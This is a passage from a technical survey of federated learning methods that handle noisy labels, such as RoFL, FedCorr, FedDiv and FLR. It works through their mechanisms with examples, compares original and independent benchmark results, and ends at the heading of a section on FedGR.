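The share of images that count towards the centroids falls from 100% to $1-\varepsilon$ over the first ten rounds. Yang and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to the true noise rate, which would be hard to know in practice.

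The centroids also have only limited protection from a client's local updates. If $s$ is the similarity between a class's old centroid and its average features in the new batch, the new centroid is $(1-s^2)$ times the old one plus $s^2$ times the new average, so a batch whose average is very different changes the centroid little. But a client with 500 images in batches of 50 makes 50 updates in five passes. If $s$ is 0.95 each time, the old centroid keeps less than 10% of the weight at each update, and almost nothing of the global centroid remains after a few batches.

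### The mislabelled truck again

Suppose each image has two features, and a truck mislabeled "automobile" has features (3, 4). The client's centroids are (1, 2) for trucks and (2, 1) for automobiles. The image's cosine similarity is 0.98 to the truck centroid and 0.89 to the automobile centroid. The nearest class is therefore "truck", which contradicts the label, so the mask is 0. If the global model gives the image probabilities of 0.7 for truck and 0.25 for automobile, the client trains on those probabilities.

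Suppose the client has mislabelled so many trucks that its automobile centroid has moved to (1, 1). The truck's similarity to that centroid is then 0.99, so the label passes the test and the client trains on "automobile". The centroid term also pulls the truck's features closer to the automobile centroid. RoFL doesn't use the global model's prediction for this example, even if it gives truck a probability of 0.99. RoFL can correct only labels that the client's own features and centroids already contradict.

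### The original results

Yang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 across 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The table gives test accuracy averaged over the last ten rounds.

| Method | No noise | 40% symmetric | 60% symmetric | 45% pair flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 89.5% | 54.8% | 35.4% | 49.5% |
| Joint optimization at each client | 88.4% | 80.1% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| RoFL | 91.5% | 88.7% | 83.0% | 88.8% |

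On Clothing1M, RoFL reached 76.4%, compared with 70.8% for FedAvg and 73.5% for joint optimization.

The global model itself contributed little to these gains. Yang and colleagues removed parts of the method at 40% symmetric noise:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No mask, no pseudo-labels | 74.5% |
| Mask, doubtful examples dropped | 77.8% |
| Local model's pseudo-labels, no mask | 74.7% |
| Mask and local model's pseudo-labels | 86.7% |
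| Mask and global model's pseudo-labels | 88.7% |

The first version, which used the local model's pseudo-labels without the mask, was almost 20 points ahead of FedAvg, presumably because it kept the centroid and entropy terms. Adding the mask gained another 12 points, and replacing the local model's pseudo-labels with the global model's gained 2 more.

The mask worked well on random errors. At 40% symmetric noise, it flagged 90.3% of the wrong labels, and 98.0% of the labels it flagged were wrong. For 1,000 images with 400 wrong labels, it would flag about 361 of the wrong labels, miss 39 and flag 7 correct labels by mistake. These detection scores don't measure how many of the flagged images then received the right class.

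All of these results are for IID data. Yang and colleagues corrupted the labels first and then divided the images among clients at random, 500 to each. At a 40% noise rate, this leaves about 95% of clients with between 36% and 44% of their labels wrong, although Yang and colleagues describe the noise as different from client to client. In two harder tests, accuracy was 89.0% when noise rates ranged from 0 to 80% across clients, and 88.6% when each client had only wrong labels for one randomly chosen class and 40% noise in the rest. In the second test, a client had no correct labels for the chosen class, so information about it must have come from other clients, through the global model or the centroids. Clients still held all the classes in similar amounts, and Yang and colleagues said that non-IID data needed more work.

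### How independent is the global model?

Over 1,000 rounds, each client takes part about 100 times and makes five passes over its data each time. By the end, the global model reflects about 500 passes over the same labels it is meant to check.

The global model has two advantages over the client's local model. It has learned from other clients' labels, and it stays fixed during local training, so a client cannot reinforce its own predictions from one pass to the next. Those predictions still feed back through the global model from round to round, but the other clients dilute their effect as long as they make different mistakes.

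Yang and colleagues' results with different numbers of clients per round fit this account. Accuracy was 78.6% with one client per round, where the "global model" is just the previous client's local model, and rose to 85.9% with two clients, 88.7% with ten and 90.1% with fifty. But using more clients per round also increases the total amount of training, so better pseudo-labels may explain only part of the rise.

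A client could remove its own influence from the global model before using it to check its labels. *FedCova* (Zhong, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) does this with a classifier made of one covariance matrix per class, which records how the features vary together. Each global matrix is a weighted average of the clients' matrices, so a client can subtract its own share exactly. The features still come from a network that trained on that client's labels, so the check is only partly independent. On CIFAR-10, switching off label correction lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 77.9%, but this does not measure the subtraction's contribution separately.

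### What the entropy term does to a wrong pseudo-label

Suppose the global model gives a truck 0.7 for automobile and 0.3 for truck, and the mask is 0. With cross-entropy alone, the local model would fit this target best by predicting the same 0.7. With the entropy term at a weight of 0.8, the loss for a predicted probability $p$ of automobile is

$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p) - 0.8\,[\,p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)\,],$$

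which is smallest at about $p = 0.87$. If the clients' average kept that value, the next round's target would be 0.87 and the best prediction 0.96. In two rounds, a doubtful error would become a confident one without any new evidence. (Real training would not reach the minimum for each image, and the other examples would also pull on the model.)

Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise depended little on the weight of the entropy term. The term is riskier when the global model is often wrong, which is likely early in training or when there are many classes.

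### Later tests

RoFL did much worse in independent experiments by Xu and colleagues, who ran an unofficial implementation in 2022 to compare it with FedCorr. On CIFAR-100 with IID data, it fell below plain FedAvg at every noise level. Without any noise, its best accuracy was 67.9%, against 72.4% for FedAvg. When 80% of clients had noise rates of at least 50%, RoFL reached 36.7% and FedAvg 44.5%. On CIFAR-10, RoFL was behind FedAvg in the three settings with the least noise and ahead in the other four.

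On the clean data, where every label is right, the mask can only do harm, by replacing a correct label with the prediction of a model that gets roughly three in ten test images wrong.

The results in FNBench were worse still. Across twelve combinations of artificial noise and non-IID data, Jiang and colleagues measured F1 scores between 1.1% and 7.3% for RoFL on CIFAR-100, while FedAvg scored between 20.5% and 45.6%. RoFL was also behind FedAvg in all twelve CIFAR-10 settings. Jiang and colleagues suppose that it is difficult to learn good centroids for 100 classes from noisy, non-IID data. They did not test this explanation, and some of their other results don't fit it well:

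| FNBench data set | Classes | Split | RoFL | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100N | 100 | IID | 16.8% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 10 | IID | 75.4% | 88.4% |
| AG News (text), symmetric noise up to 40% | 4 | Dirichlet, $\beta = 1$ | 30.7% | 63.1% |
| Clothing1M | 14 | Random | 71.8% | 69.3% |

Measured by F1 score, RoFL failed on IID data with 100 classes and did little better than guessing on news articles with only four classes. But on Clothing1M, measured by best accuracy, it was the best method in the benchmark.

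### Which explanations have support

Several experiments show that distributing classes unevenly across clients hurts RoFL more than FedAvg. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Federated Learning against Noisy Labels via Local Self-Regularization*, tested both methods on Fashion-MNIST with 40% pair flips. RoFL's accuracy fell from 88.2% on IID data to 70.5% when each client had five of the ten classes, while FedAvg's fell from 63.1% to 57.0%. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, reducing the chance that a client holds a given class from 70% to 30% lowered RoFL's accuracy by 19 points and FedAvg's by 11. Gholami, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *FedSIR*, found the same pattern with ten clients and 30% noise. Between their most even and most uneven splits, RoFL fell from 78.5% to 43.7% and FedAvg from 84.6% to 73.7%, though the number of clean clients also changed.

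The effect of the number of classes is harder to isolate. Zhong and colleagues found that RoFL beat FedAvg in 11 of 12 noisy CIFAR-10 settings but in only two of six on CIFAR-100. However, Zhong and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and the FNBench team all used a larger network for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. In FNBench, switching to the larger network on CIFAR-10 lowered RoFL's score by about 5 points and raised FedAvg's by 3.

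Small samples may also make the centroids inaccurate. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, a batch of 50 had about five images per class. In FNBench, a batch of 64 CIFAR-100 images usually has one image of a class or none, so one mislabelled image can move a centroid far. Zhong and colleagues also blame the centroids, arguing that wrong labels shift averages directly. When they added class averages to their covariance classifier, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 76.9%. This supports their explanation indirectly, since RoFL uses its averages differently.

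Short training is another plausible cause. FNBench ran the image methods for 120 rounds, with a 24-round warm-up for RoFL. After 24 rounds, a randomly initialized network probably gets most CIFAR-100 images wrong, and RoFL would then train it on those errors and make it more confident in them. On Clothing1M the network was pre-trained, so its early predictions should have been much better. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2022) used the same type of network as Yang and colleagues, with IID data and 100 rounds. In their experiments, RoFL reached only 60.4% on CIFAR-10 at 40% symmetric noise, though it still beat FedAvg's 46.1%. But Xu and colleagues used a 400-round warm-up on CIFAR-100 and RoFL still lost, so short training cannot be the whole explanation.

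All five retests come from researchers with rival methods, who had less reason to tune RoFL carefully. Still, a method that needs careful tuning is poorly suited to a federation without clean data to tune it on. Even on Clothing1M, where RoFL did best, no retest came close to the original 76.4%. Xu and colleagues measured 70.4%, level with FedAvg, and Zhong and colleagues measured 59.8%, well ahead of FedAvg's 41.1%.

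### The privacy objection

Centroids also give the server information that it does not receive in ordinary federated training. Jiang, Sun and colleagues object that centroids are intermediate outputs of the network, from which an attacker might reconstruct private information about the images, and Xu and colleagues raise the same concern. Neither group demonstrated an attack on RoFL, and model parameters can also leak information, so it is unclear how much the centroids add to the privacy risk.

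The risk is probably greatest for rare classes, because a hospital with a single scan of a rare disease would send a centroid close to that scan's features, while an average over hundreds of scans hides each one fairly well. RoFL's update rule makes this worse, because the centroid a client sends depends mostly on the last few batches. Xu and colleagues' own method, FedCorr, has each client send one extra number with its model instead of centroids.

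## FedCorr: changing only the labels the global model confidently rejects

RoFL trains on the global model's prediction whenever an image's label disagrees with the client's centroids, even if the prediction is little better than a guess. The first stage of FedCorr, which Xu and colleagues published in 2022, changes a label only if the client appears noisy, the label has a high loss, and the global model gives a different class a fairly high probability. The second stage trains on the cleaner clients and then corrects labels on the remaining noisy ones. The third runs ordinary FedAvg on all the data, with the corrected labels.

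*Federated Noisy Client Learning* (Tam, Li and colleagues, 2021) had already used a simpler version of this idea. It scores each client by the quality of its data and by how far its model diverges from the global one. At clients with poor scores, it relabels the examples on which the global model's confidence passes a threshold. In one of the paper's two noise scenarios, a noisy client has no correct labels, as if a sensor had failed. Relabelling is safe there because there are no correct labels to overwrite. It is riskier at clients that hold a mixture of right and wrong labels, the case FedCorr was designed for.

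### Finding the noisy clients

The first stage makes several passes over the clients, five in the CIFAR-10 experiments. In each pass, all 100 clients train the model one at a time on their own data, each starting from the previous client's result. This stage doesn't average the clients' models, so the "global model" at the end of a pass is the model the last client produced, though it has been trained on every client's data.

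After training, each client computes the single extra number that it sends to the server, a score called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). The score describes how the model's predictions for the client's images are spread out. Each prediction is a list of class probabilities, which one can picture as a point in space. If the labels are correct, the points gather tightly around a few corners, one for each class. Wrong labels pull points away from the corners in many directions, so the clusters become more diffuse. For each point $x$, the client measures the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to its $k = 20$ nearest neighbours, of which $r_{max}$ is the largest, and computes

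$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_i}{r_{max}}\right)^{-1}.$$

With four neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the result is about 1.7. With distances 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, it is about 5.8. Neighbours cluster near the outer edge when the points spread in many directions, because more of a ball's volume lies near its surface in higher dimensions. The client sends the average over all its images.

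The server adds up each client's scores over the passes and fits two bell curves to the totals, much as DivideMix does with losses. It counts clients in the higher group as noisy. Xu and colleagues use totals because scores from a single pass become less informative over time. In their example, the two groups' single-pass scores began to overlap after the fourth pass, but the totals still separated them. They suggest that the model was memorizing wrong labels by then, and that earlier corrections had made mildly noisy clients look clean. They acknowledge that a noisy client joining late would have a low total and could be mistaken for a clean one.

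Fitting two bell curves to any set of scores will usually split it into two groups, so the server is likely to label some clients noisy even when all of them are clean, and some clean even when all of them are noisy.

### Choosing which labels to change

A client in the noisy group then does the following at the end of each pass:

1. It fits two bell curves to the losses of its own examples under its local model. The high-loss group contains the suspected errors, and the group's share of the data is the client's estimated noise rate.
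2. From the suspected errors, it takes the half with the highest loss under the global model.
3. For each of these, it replaces the label with the class the global model predicts, provided that the model gives that class a probability of at least 0.5.

On Clothing1M, Xu and colleagues took the top 80% in the second step and required a probability of 0.9 in the third.

The global model gives the truck labelled "automobile" a probability of 0.7 for truck and 0.2 for automobile. If the image is among the half with the highest losses, its label becomes "truck". Under the Clothing1M settings, the client would keep the wrong label because 0.7 is below the threshold of 0.9. With that threshold, the client replaces only labels that have a probability of at most 0.1, and therefore a loss of at least 2.3.

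FedCorr takes only half of the suspected errors in each pass, so it corrects labels gradually. With a perfect filter and a perfect model, it would fix half of the wrong labels in the first pass and 97% within five. The gradual pace matters because FedCorr has no separate warm-up and starts relabelling after a single pass, when the model is at its weakest.

Unlike RoFL, FedCorr overwrites the labels. A replaced label agrees with the global model, so it will probably have a low loss in the next pass, and the client is unlikely to flag it again. If the replacement was wrong, the model keeps training on its own mistake. The client also misses wrong labels that the model has already memorized, because their loss is low from the start.

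To slow memorization, clients train with mixup during this stage, and noisy clients also pay a penalty for moving away from the model they received:

$$\beta\,\hat\mu_k\,\lVert w_k - w\rVert^2 .$$

Here $w$ is the received model, $w_k$ is the client's own version, $\hat\mu_k$ is the client's estimated noise rate and $\beta$ is 5. A client with an estimated rate of 60% has a penalty weight of 3, and a client in the clean group has no penalty.

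### Fine-tuning on the cleaner clients

The second stage runs FedAvg for 500 rounds, using only clients whose estimated noise rate is at most 10%. Some of these clients were clean from the start, and others may qualify because the first stage corrected their labels. The model then relabels the other clients' data. This time there is no loss filter and no limit of one half, so a label changes wherever the model assigns another class a probability of at least 0.5.

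FedCorr's main protection against confirmation bias is that it trains the model for 500 rounds without the noisiest clients before using it to check their labels. The model is not fully independent of those labels, because it started from one that had been trained on those clients' data five times. All clients return in the third stage, which lasts another 450 rounds.

### The same filter at two clients

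A client's noise rate still matters when only some of its labels can change. The table shows one relabelling step for two clients with 1,000 labels each, using invented numbers.

| | Noisy client | Nearly clean client |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels at the start | 300 | 50 |
| Wrong labels flagged | 240 | 40 |
| Right labels flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Wrong labels fixed | 180 | 30 |
| Right labels spoiled | 42 | 57 |
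| Wrong labels at the end | 162 | 77 |

In both columns, the filter catches 80% of the wrong labels and flags 10% of the right ones. The model then fixes 75% of the flagged wrong labels and makes 60% of the flagged right ones wrong. The 60% is much higher than the model's usual error rate because the filter picks out images that are hard for the model to classify. Even though these rates are the same for both clients, the number of wrong labels falls by almost half for the first client and rises by half for the second.

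The second client does worse because it has more right labels to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. With a noise rate of $\varepsilon$, the step fixes a share $0.8 \times 0.75\,\varepsilon = 0.6\,\varepsilon$ of all labels and spoils $0.1 \times 0.6\,(1-\varepsilon) = 0.06\,(1-\varepsilon)$. The two shares are equal when $\varepsilon$ is about 9%. Below that rate the client is better off keeping its labels as they are, and a client that starts with no wrong labels would end up with 60.

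A stricter confidence threshold would not suit both clients either. Suppose the model then fixes 50% of the flagged wrong labels instead of 75%, and spoils 20% of the flagged right labels instead of 60%. The nearly clean client would finish with 49 wrong labels instead of 77, but the noisy one would have 194 instead of 162.

Uneven classes make the problem worse, and Wen and colleagues name FedCorr among the methods their objection about rare classes applies to. If rare classes raised the share of correct labels that the filter flags from 10% to 20%, the break-even noise rate would rise from 9% to about 17%.

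FedCorr leaves the clean group's labels alone. This worked well in a CIFAR-10 experiment where about 60% of the clients were noisy. Xu and colleagues report that the estimated noise rate of most clean clients was exactly zero, so the first stage added no errors to those clients' labels. Of the five clients whose labels they show in detail, one had started without errors, and the corrections introduced only a few.

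### What the corrections contributed

The next table gives the best test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with IID data. The first column shows the share of noisy clients and the lowest noise rate a noisy client could have. Each of the last three columns is for FedCorr with one part removed.

| Noise | FedAvg | FedCorr | No correction | No third stage | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 93.8% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 92.7% |
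| 40% of clients, from 0% | 89.5% | 94.0% | 93.7% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| 40% of clients, from 50% | 88.3% | 94.2% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 92.6% |
| 60% of clients, from 0% | 86.1% | 92.9% | 92.2% | 92.2% | 91.4% |
| 60% of clients, from 50% | 81.2% | 92.5% | 91.8% | 91.5% | 89.3% |
| 80% of clients, from 0% | 82.9% | 91.5% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| 80% of clients, from 50% | 72.0% | 90.6% | 88.8% | 89.0% | 83.8% |

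FedCorr is much more accurate than FedAvg at high noise, but label correction explains little of the difference. Removing it lowers accuracy by between 0.3 and 1.8 points when there is noise. In the bottom row, FedCorr without any correction still beats FedAvg by almost 17 points.

Removing fine-tuning lowers accuracy more, by up to 6.8 points. Part of that loss may come from less training, since the version without fine-tuning uses only half the communication. Mixup adds 2.8 to 7.3 points. Visiting clients one at a time in the first stage has the largest effect, adding 8 to 18 points. Xu and colleagues think this preserves information about each client that averaging would blur. A simpler explanation is that visiting 100 clients in turn updates the model 100 times per pass, while averaging groups of ten would update it only ten times for the same communication.

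Leaving out correction has almost the same effect as leaving out the third stage, with the two columns within 0.3 points of each other in every row. Correcting the noisy clients' labels seems to help mainly by making their data usable in the third stage. Without correction, training on those clients again seems to add nothing to the best accuracy. But best accuracy probably understates the benefit of correction, because it ignores any decline after the best round. Xu and colleagues found that correction made training much more stable, especially in the third stage, which matters when a federation has no clean data for choosing its best round.

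FedCorr reached 94.2% accuracy with 40% noisy clients and 93.8% with none, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between runs on clean data (0.41 points). Xu and colleagues remark that correction can add label noise, which would explain why the cleanest data did not give the best result. The invented count above is consistent with that explanation, but their ablation doesn't support it, because removing correction on clean data lowered accuracy by about a point instead of raising it.

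FedCorr kept its lead over FedAvg on harder data. On non-IID CIFAR-10, with 60% of clients having noise rates of at least 50%, its accuracy ranged from 81.6% to 90.5% depending on how uneven the split was, compared with 67.8% to 78.9% for FedAvg. On CIFAR-100 with the heaviest noise, FedCorr reached 59.1% and FedAvg 44.5%. The gain on Clothing1M was only about 2 points, from 70.5% to 72.6%.

### When no client is clean

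In all these artificial-noise experiments, at least a fifth of the clients were expected to be clean. Amgain, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Local K-Similarity Constraint for Federated Learning with Label Noise*, argue that FedCorr needs enough clients with little or no label noise. Otherwise, the model has no good data to warm up on, and its corrections become unreliable. Their own method relies on a fixed network, pre-trained without labels, rather than on the global model's predictions. Each client uses this network to find images that look alike and trains its model to represent them in similar ways.

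*Learning Locally, Revising Globally*, which proposes the rival method FedGR, includes a direct test. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy averaged over the last ten rounds, so its figures are not comparable with the best accuracies above. "DivideMix" means that each client ran DivideMix on its own data.

| Split | Noise rate at noisy clients | Noisy clients | FedAvg | DivideMix | FedCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
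| IID | No noise | None | 92.6% | – | 92.6% |
| IID | Symmetric, 50 to 100% | 60% | 61.6% | 76.5% | 92.0% |
| IID | Symmetric, 50 to 100% | All | 23.9% | 68.5% | 55.1% |
| IID | Asymmetric, 20 to 40% | 60% | 83.5% | 85.5% | 83.8% |
| IID | Asymmetric, 20 to 40% | All | 70.4% | 86.2% | 83.1% |
| Non-IID | No noise | None | 87.1% | – | 77.1% |
| Non-IID | Symmetric, 50 to 100% | 60% | 39.5% | 58.9% | 78.9% |
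| Non-IID | Symmetric, 50 to 100% | All | 17.3% | 38.4% | 29.4% |
| Non-IID | Asymmetric, 20 to 40% | 60% | 70.0% | 73.1% | 57.9% |
| Non-IID | Asymmetric, 20 to 40% | All | 53.7% | 71.5% | 55.7% |

With symmetric noise at every client, FedCorr fell to 55.12% on evenly split data and 29.42% on non-IID data. It still beat FedAvg, but in both cases it did worse than clients that ran DivideMix on their own losses and predictions.

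Between those rows, the clean clients disappear and the average noise rate also rises from 45% to 75%. The asymmetric rows help to separate the two effects, because making every client noisy there only lowered FedCorr's accuracy on IID data from 83.8% to 83.1%. FedCorr evidently needs some clients that are clean enough, but they don't have to be perfectly clean.

This is probably because the server still sorts the clients into two groups, gives the less noisy group an estimated noise rate of zero, leaves its labels unchanged and uses it for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then relabels the other clients' data. If the noise rates run from 50% to 100% and the server splits the clients down the middle, the "clean" group has about 62% noise. If they run from 20% to 40%, it has about 25%, which a network can tolerate much better.

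The rerun also suggests that FedCorr can reduce accuracy when no labels are wrong. On clean, non-IID data, it was 10 points less accurate than FedAvg, though its results varied widely over the three runs, and fine-tuning on a subset of the clients could account for some of the loss. On clean, non-IID CIFAR-100, however, FedCorr reached 64.5% and FedAvg 63.9%.

### FedDiv: one filter for all clients

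FedCorr's clients each fit their own bell curves. A small client may have too few examples to do this well, and a clean client's filter will flag correct labels because it fits two groups. *FedDiv* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces these separate filters with a shared one. Each client fits two bell curves to its losses and sends the server six numbers, the mean, variance and weight of each curve. The server averages them over all clients, including those that did not take part in the current round, and sends the result back as the shared filter.

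In an invented example with equal variances and weights, a clean client has curves centred on losses of 0.1 and 0.6, and an equally large noisy client has them at 0.3 and 3.1. Using only its own curves, the clean client would flag every label with a loss above 0.35, the midpoint between them. The shared filter's curves are centred on 0.2 and 1.85, which raises the threshold to about 1.03, so a correctly labelled but difficult image with a loss of 0.6 is no longer flagged.

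If the shared filter flags no more than about 10% of a client's labels, FedDiv treats the client as clean and trains on all its labels as they are. The nearly clean client in the worked count had 135 of its 1,000 labels flagged, which is over this limit, so the rule would protect it only if the filter were more accurate. At other clients, FedDiv replaces a flagged label with the global model's predicted class if the model's confidence is at least 0.75, and otherwise leaves the image out. FedDiv repeats the split from the original labels every round, so a wrong correction need not be permanent.

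FedDiv then trains only on images for which the global and local models predict the same class. A local model trained mostly on trucks tends to predict "truck" too often, so FedDiv first adjusts the local model's predictions by subtracting $0.5 \ln p$ from its raw score for each class, where $p$ is the average probability the model has recently given that class. If $p$ is 0.5 for trucks and 0.02 for ships, the adjustment multiplies the odds of ship against truck by 5. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the local model started the round as a copy of the global one.

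FedDiv's largest gains over FedCorr were on CIFAR-100. With 80% of clients noisy at rates from 50%, it reached 65.5%, compared with FedCorr's 59.1%. On IID CIFAR-10 the improvement was at most 1.5 points, on non-IID CIFAR-10 it was 2.7 to 3.9 points, and on Clothing1M it was 0.4. The ablation, on non-IID data, again credits the filter more than the relabelling:

| Version of FedDiv | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
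|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.3% | 74.5% |
| Shared filter from the current round's clients only | 83.2% | 73.1% |
| Separate filter at each client | 81.3% | 71.4% |
| No agreement check | 82.8% | 73.7% |
| No agreement check, no relabelling | 82.2% | 73.1% |

Sharing the filter adds 3 to 4 points. Relabelling with the agreement check off adds only about 0.6 points, well within the variation between runs.

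On non-IID data, FedDiv also includes a penalty, like the one in joint optimization, that pushes each client's average prediction towards equal shares of all classes. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on CIFAR-100, even though one might expect the penalty to hurt clients that lack some of the classes.

These gains did not carry over to the FedGR rerun. On IID data with asymmetric noise, FedDiv did very well, scoring 93.7% with 60% of clients noisy and 92.9% with all of them noisy. With heavy symmetric noise at every client, it averaged only 33.1%, and its results varied widely between runs. On non-IID data, even when 40% of the clients were clean, it scored 20.8% with symmetric noise and 26.9% with asymmetric noise, far below plain FedAvg. The rerun divided the classes among clients differently from the original experiments. Under a very uneven split, losses may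 differ too much between clients for one filter to fit them all, and the penalty for unequal classes may also start to hurt performance. Neither explanation has been tested, and the rerun may also have been poorly tuned.

### FedClean: a local and a global correction

Even with a shared filter, the global model must be trustworthy. In *FedClean*, Jiang and Zhang (2025) try to build such a model without assuming that any client is clean. Each client first uses a method designed for pooled data to select those of its own examples whose labels look reliable. The clients then train the global model only on these examples, so the clean data come from many clients instead of a few clean ones.

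The correction comes afterwards, in two steps. According to Jiang and Zhang, the first step uses what the client has learned from its own data, and the second uses the global model's predictions. A new rule for combining the clients' models then gives noisy data less influence.

The two sources of correction can make up for each other's weaknesses. A client that consistently makes the same mistake needs the global model to correct it. But if a hospital holds most of the federation's scans of a rare disease, its own model may recognize the disease better than the global one, and the second step could then replace a correct label with a wrong one.

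Jiang and Zhang report that FedClean outperforms earlier federated methods and remains effective when every client has wrong labels. It therefore addresses FedCorr's weakness more directly than FedDiv does. But according to Wen and colleagues, FedClean still uses the loss to judge whether a given label is consistent with the inferred one, so it may also mistake a correct label from a rare class for a wrong one.

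## FLR and FedGR: does the global model memorize fewer wrong labels?

FedCorr and FedDiv both correct labels with the global model's predictions. That makes sense only if the global model has memorized fewer wrong labels than the clients' own models have. The papers on two other methods, FLR and FedGR, measured whether it has. FLR (federated label-mixture regularization), by Kim and colleagues, pulls each client's model towards earlier predictions of the global and local models. FedGR (federated global reviser), introduced in *Learning Locally, Revising Globally* (ICML 2026), replaces labels directly.

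### Before and after averaging

Kim and colleagues ran plain FedAvg on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them in each round. They tested the models on the training images at two moments, right after a client's local training and right after the server averaged the local models. For a mislabelled image, a model may repeat the wrong label (memorization), predict the true class or predict some third class. These are the shares in the last round:

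| Data and model | Correctly labelled images: right prediction | Mislabelled images: memorized | True class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID, local | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IID, global | 90.9% | 72.3% | 16.6% | 11.2% |
| Non-IID, local | 95.4% | 80.5% | 12.4% | 7.1% |
| Non-IID, global | 69.1% | 32.4% | 33.0% | 34.6% |

Averaging clearly reduces memorization. The difference between the IID and non-IID rows is harder to interpret because the noise also differs. In the IID experiment, 80% of clients were noisy and about 36% of all labels were wrong, while in the non-IID experiment every client was noisy and about 45% of labels were wrong. The non-IID global model memorized less even though more labels were wrong, probably because it fitted everything less well, including the correct labels, of which it reproduced only 69.1%.

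Suppose a model's predictions replace every label in a set of 1,000 non-IID images, 450 of them mislabelled. At the rates in the table, the global model would fix about 148 labels and make 170 correct ones wrong, while the local models would fix 56 and spoil 25. For 1,000 IID images with 360 wrong labels, the global model would fix 60 and spoil 58, and the local models would change almost nothing. These figures are rough because the rates are averages over clients with very different amounts of noise. The global model memorizes fewer wrong labels, but by the end of plain training it is too inaccurate to relabel everything. Relabelling with it requires a filter, or a training method that limits memorization from the start.

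### How FLR limits memorization

FLR is such a training method. It adapts early-learning regularization, the remedy for pooled data that Liu, Razavian and colleagues proposed in 2020. The client keeps all its labels and stores two running averages for each image $i$: $s_i$ for the global model's predictions and $m_i$ for the local model's. It mixes them into a target $t_i$:

$$s_i \leftarrow \beta s_i + (1-\beta)\,p_i^{global}, \qquad m_i \leftarrow \gamma m_i + (1-\gamma)\,p_i, \qquad t_i = \alpha s_i + (1-\alpha)\,m_i .$$

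The loss then combines the usual cross-entropy with a term that rewards agreement with the target:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[-\ln p_{i,y_i} + \lambda \ln\big(1 - p_i\cdot t_i\big)\Big].$$

The product $p_i \cdot t_i$ is close to 1 when the prediction and the target both put nearly all their probability on the same class. The logarithm then becomes very negative, which lowers the loss. Kim and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2 for symmetric noise on CIFAR-10.

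Suppose the local model gives the truck labelled "automobile" a probability of 0.6 for truck and 0.4 for automobile. Cross-entropy alone pushes the truck score down with a strength of 0.6. If the earlier predictions were right and the target is 0.8 truck and 0.2 automobile, FLR's second term pushes the score up with a strength of 0.65, so the wrong label has almost no effect. If the earlier predictions were wrong and the target is 0.2 truck and 0.8 automobile, the second term also pushes the score down, and the total strength rises to 1.11, nearly double that of cross-entropy alone.

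A target with all its probability on another class would override the given label. With two classes and $\lambda = 2$, the client would train away from the given label exactly as strongly as plain training would push it towards that label. This is in effect relabelling without a confidence threshold.

The three weights change during training. The global share $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 0.9, because the global model is inaccurate at first. The local average starts after 50 rounds, with $\gamma = 0.5$. The global average starts halfway through, with $\beta = 0.7$, because when the noise was severe, Kim and colleagues saw the global model itself memorize labels in the second half of training.

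At the beginning, the target is the local model's current prediction, so the extra term only rewards certainty. Kim and colleagues also tested this reward by itself. In the IID setting from the table above, it raised test accuracy from 67.8% to 83.1%, while the full method reached 87.1%. About four fifths of FLR's improvement therefore required neither stored predictions nor the global model.

### Local, global and mixed targets

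Kim and colleagues then compared targets made from only local predictions, only global predictions, or both:

| Data | Target | Memorized, local models | Memorized, global model | True class found, global model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | None | 100.0% | 72.3% | 16.6% | 67.9% |
| IID | Local | 77.9% | 14.2% | 80.3% | 83.9% |
| IID | Global | 39.2% | 14.5% | 77.9% | 85.8% |
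| IID | Mixed | 16.0% | 11.4% | 79.3% | 87.1% |
| Non-IID | None | 80.5% | 32.4% | 33.0% | 66.5% |
| Non-IID | Local | 49.8% | 11.0% | 62.5% | 81.1% |
| Non-IID | Global | 20.7% | 14.1% | 74.6% | 82.1% |
| Non-IID | Mixed | 15.4% | 8.1% | 70.4% | 83.0% |

The second row is the best evidence that averaging reduces memorization. With local targets on IID data, the clients' models still memorized 77.9% of the wrong labels, but the global model averaged from them memorized only 14.2%.

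Kim and colleagues' conclusion that global predictions do more to reduce memorization on non-IID data holds for the local models but not for the global model. The global model memorized slightly more with the global target than with the local one, but it also predicted the true class for 74.6% of mislabelled images instead of 62.5%.

The mixed target had the least memorization and the highest test accuracy in both settings. But on non-IID data, the global model predicted a third class for 21.5% of the mislabelled images with the mixed target, compared with 11.3% with the global target. Anyone who wants to use the model's predictions as new labels might therefore prefer the global target. The mixed target's lead in test accuracy was only about one point, which is about how much similar experiments in the paper vary between runs.

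FLR did well on harder data too. On IID CIFAR-100, where 60% of clients had noisy labels at rates from zero upwards, it reached 59.1% accuracy, compared with 43.0% for FedAvg and 53.2% for FedCorr. Adding FLR's loss to FedCorr raised accuracy to 67.9%. Under the heaviest symmetric noise, though, a federated version of DivideMix reached 43.6% and FLR 40.2%. On Clothing1M, FLR reached 69.8% and FedAvg 67.7%.

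Kim and colleagues say that FLR isn't designed for extreme class imbalance and that its running averages take extra memory and computation. A phone would have to keep two lists of probabilities for every image. A rarely selected client would also train on old targets, since it updates them only when it takes part.

### How FedGR sorts and replaces labels

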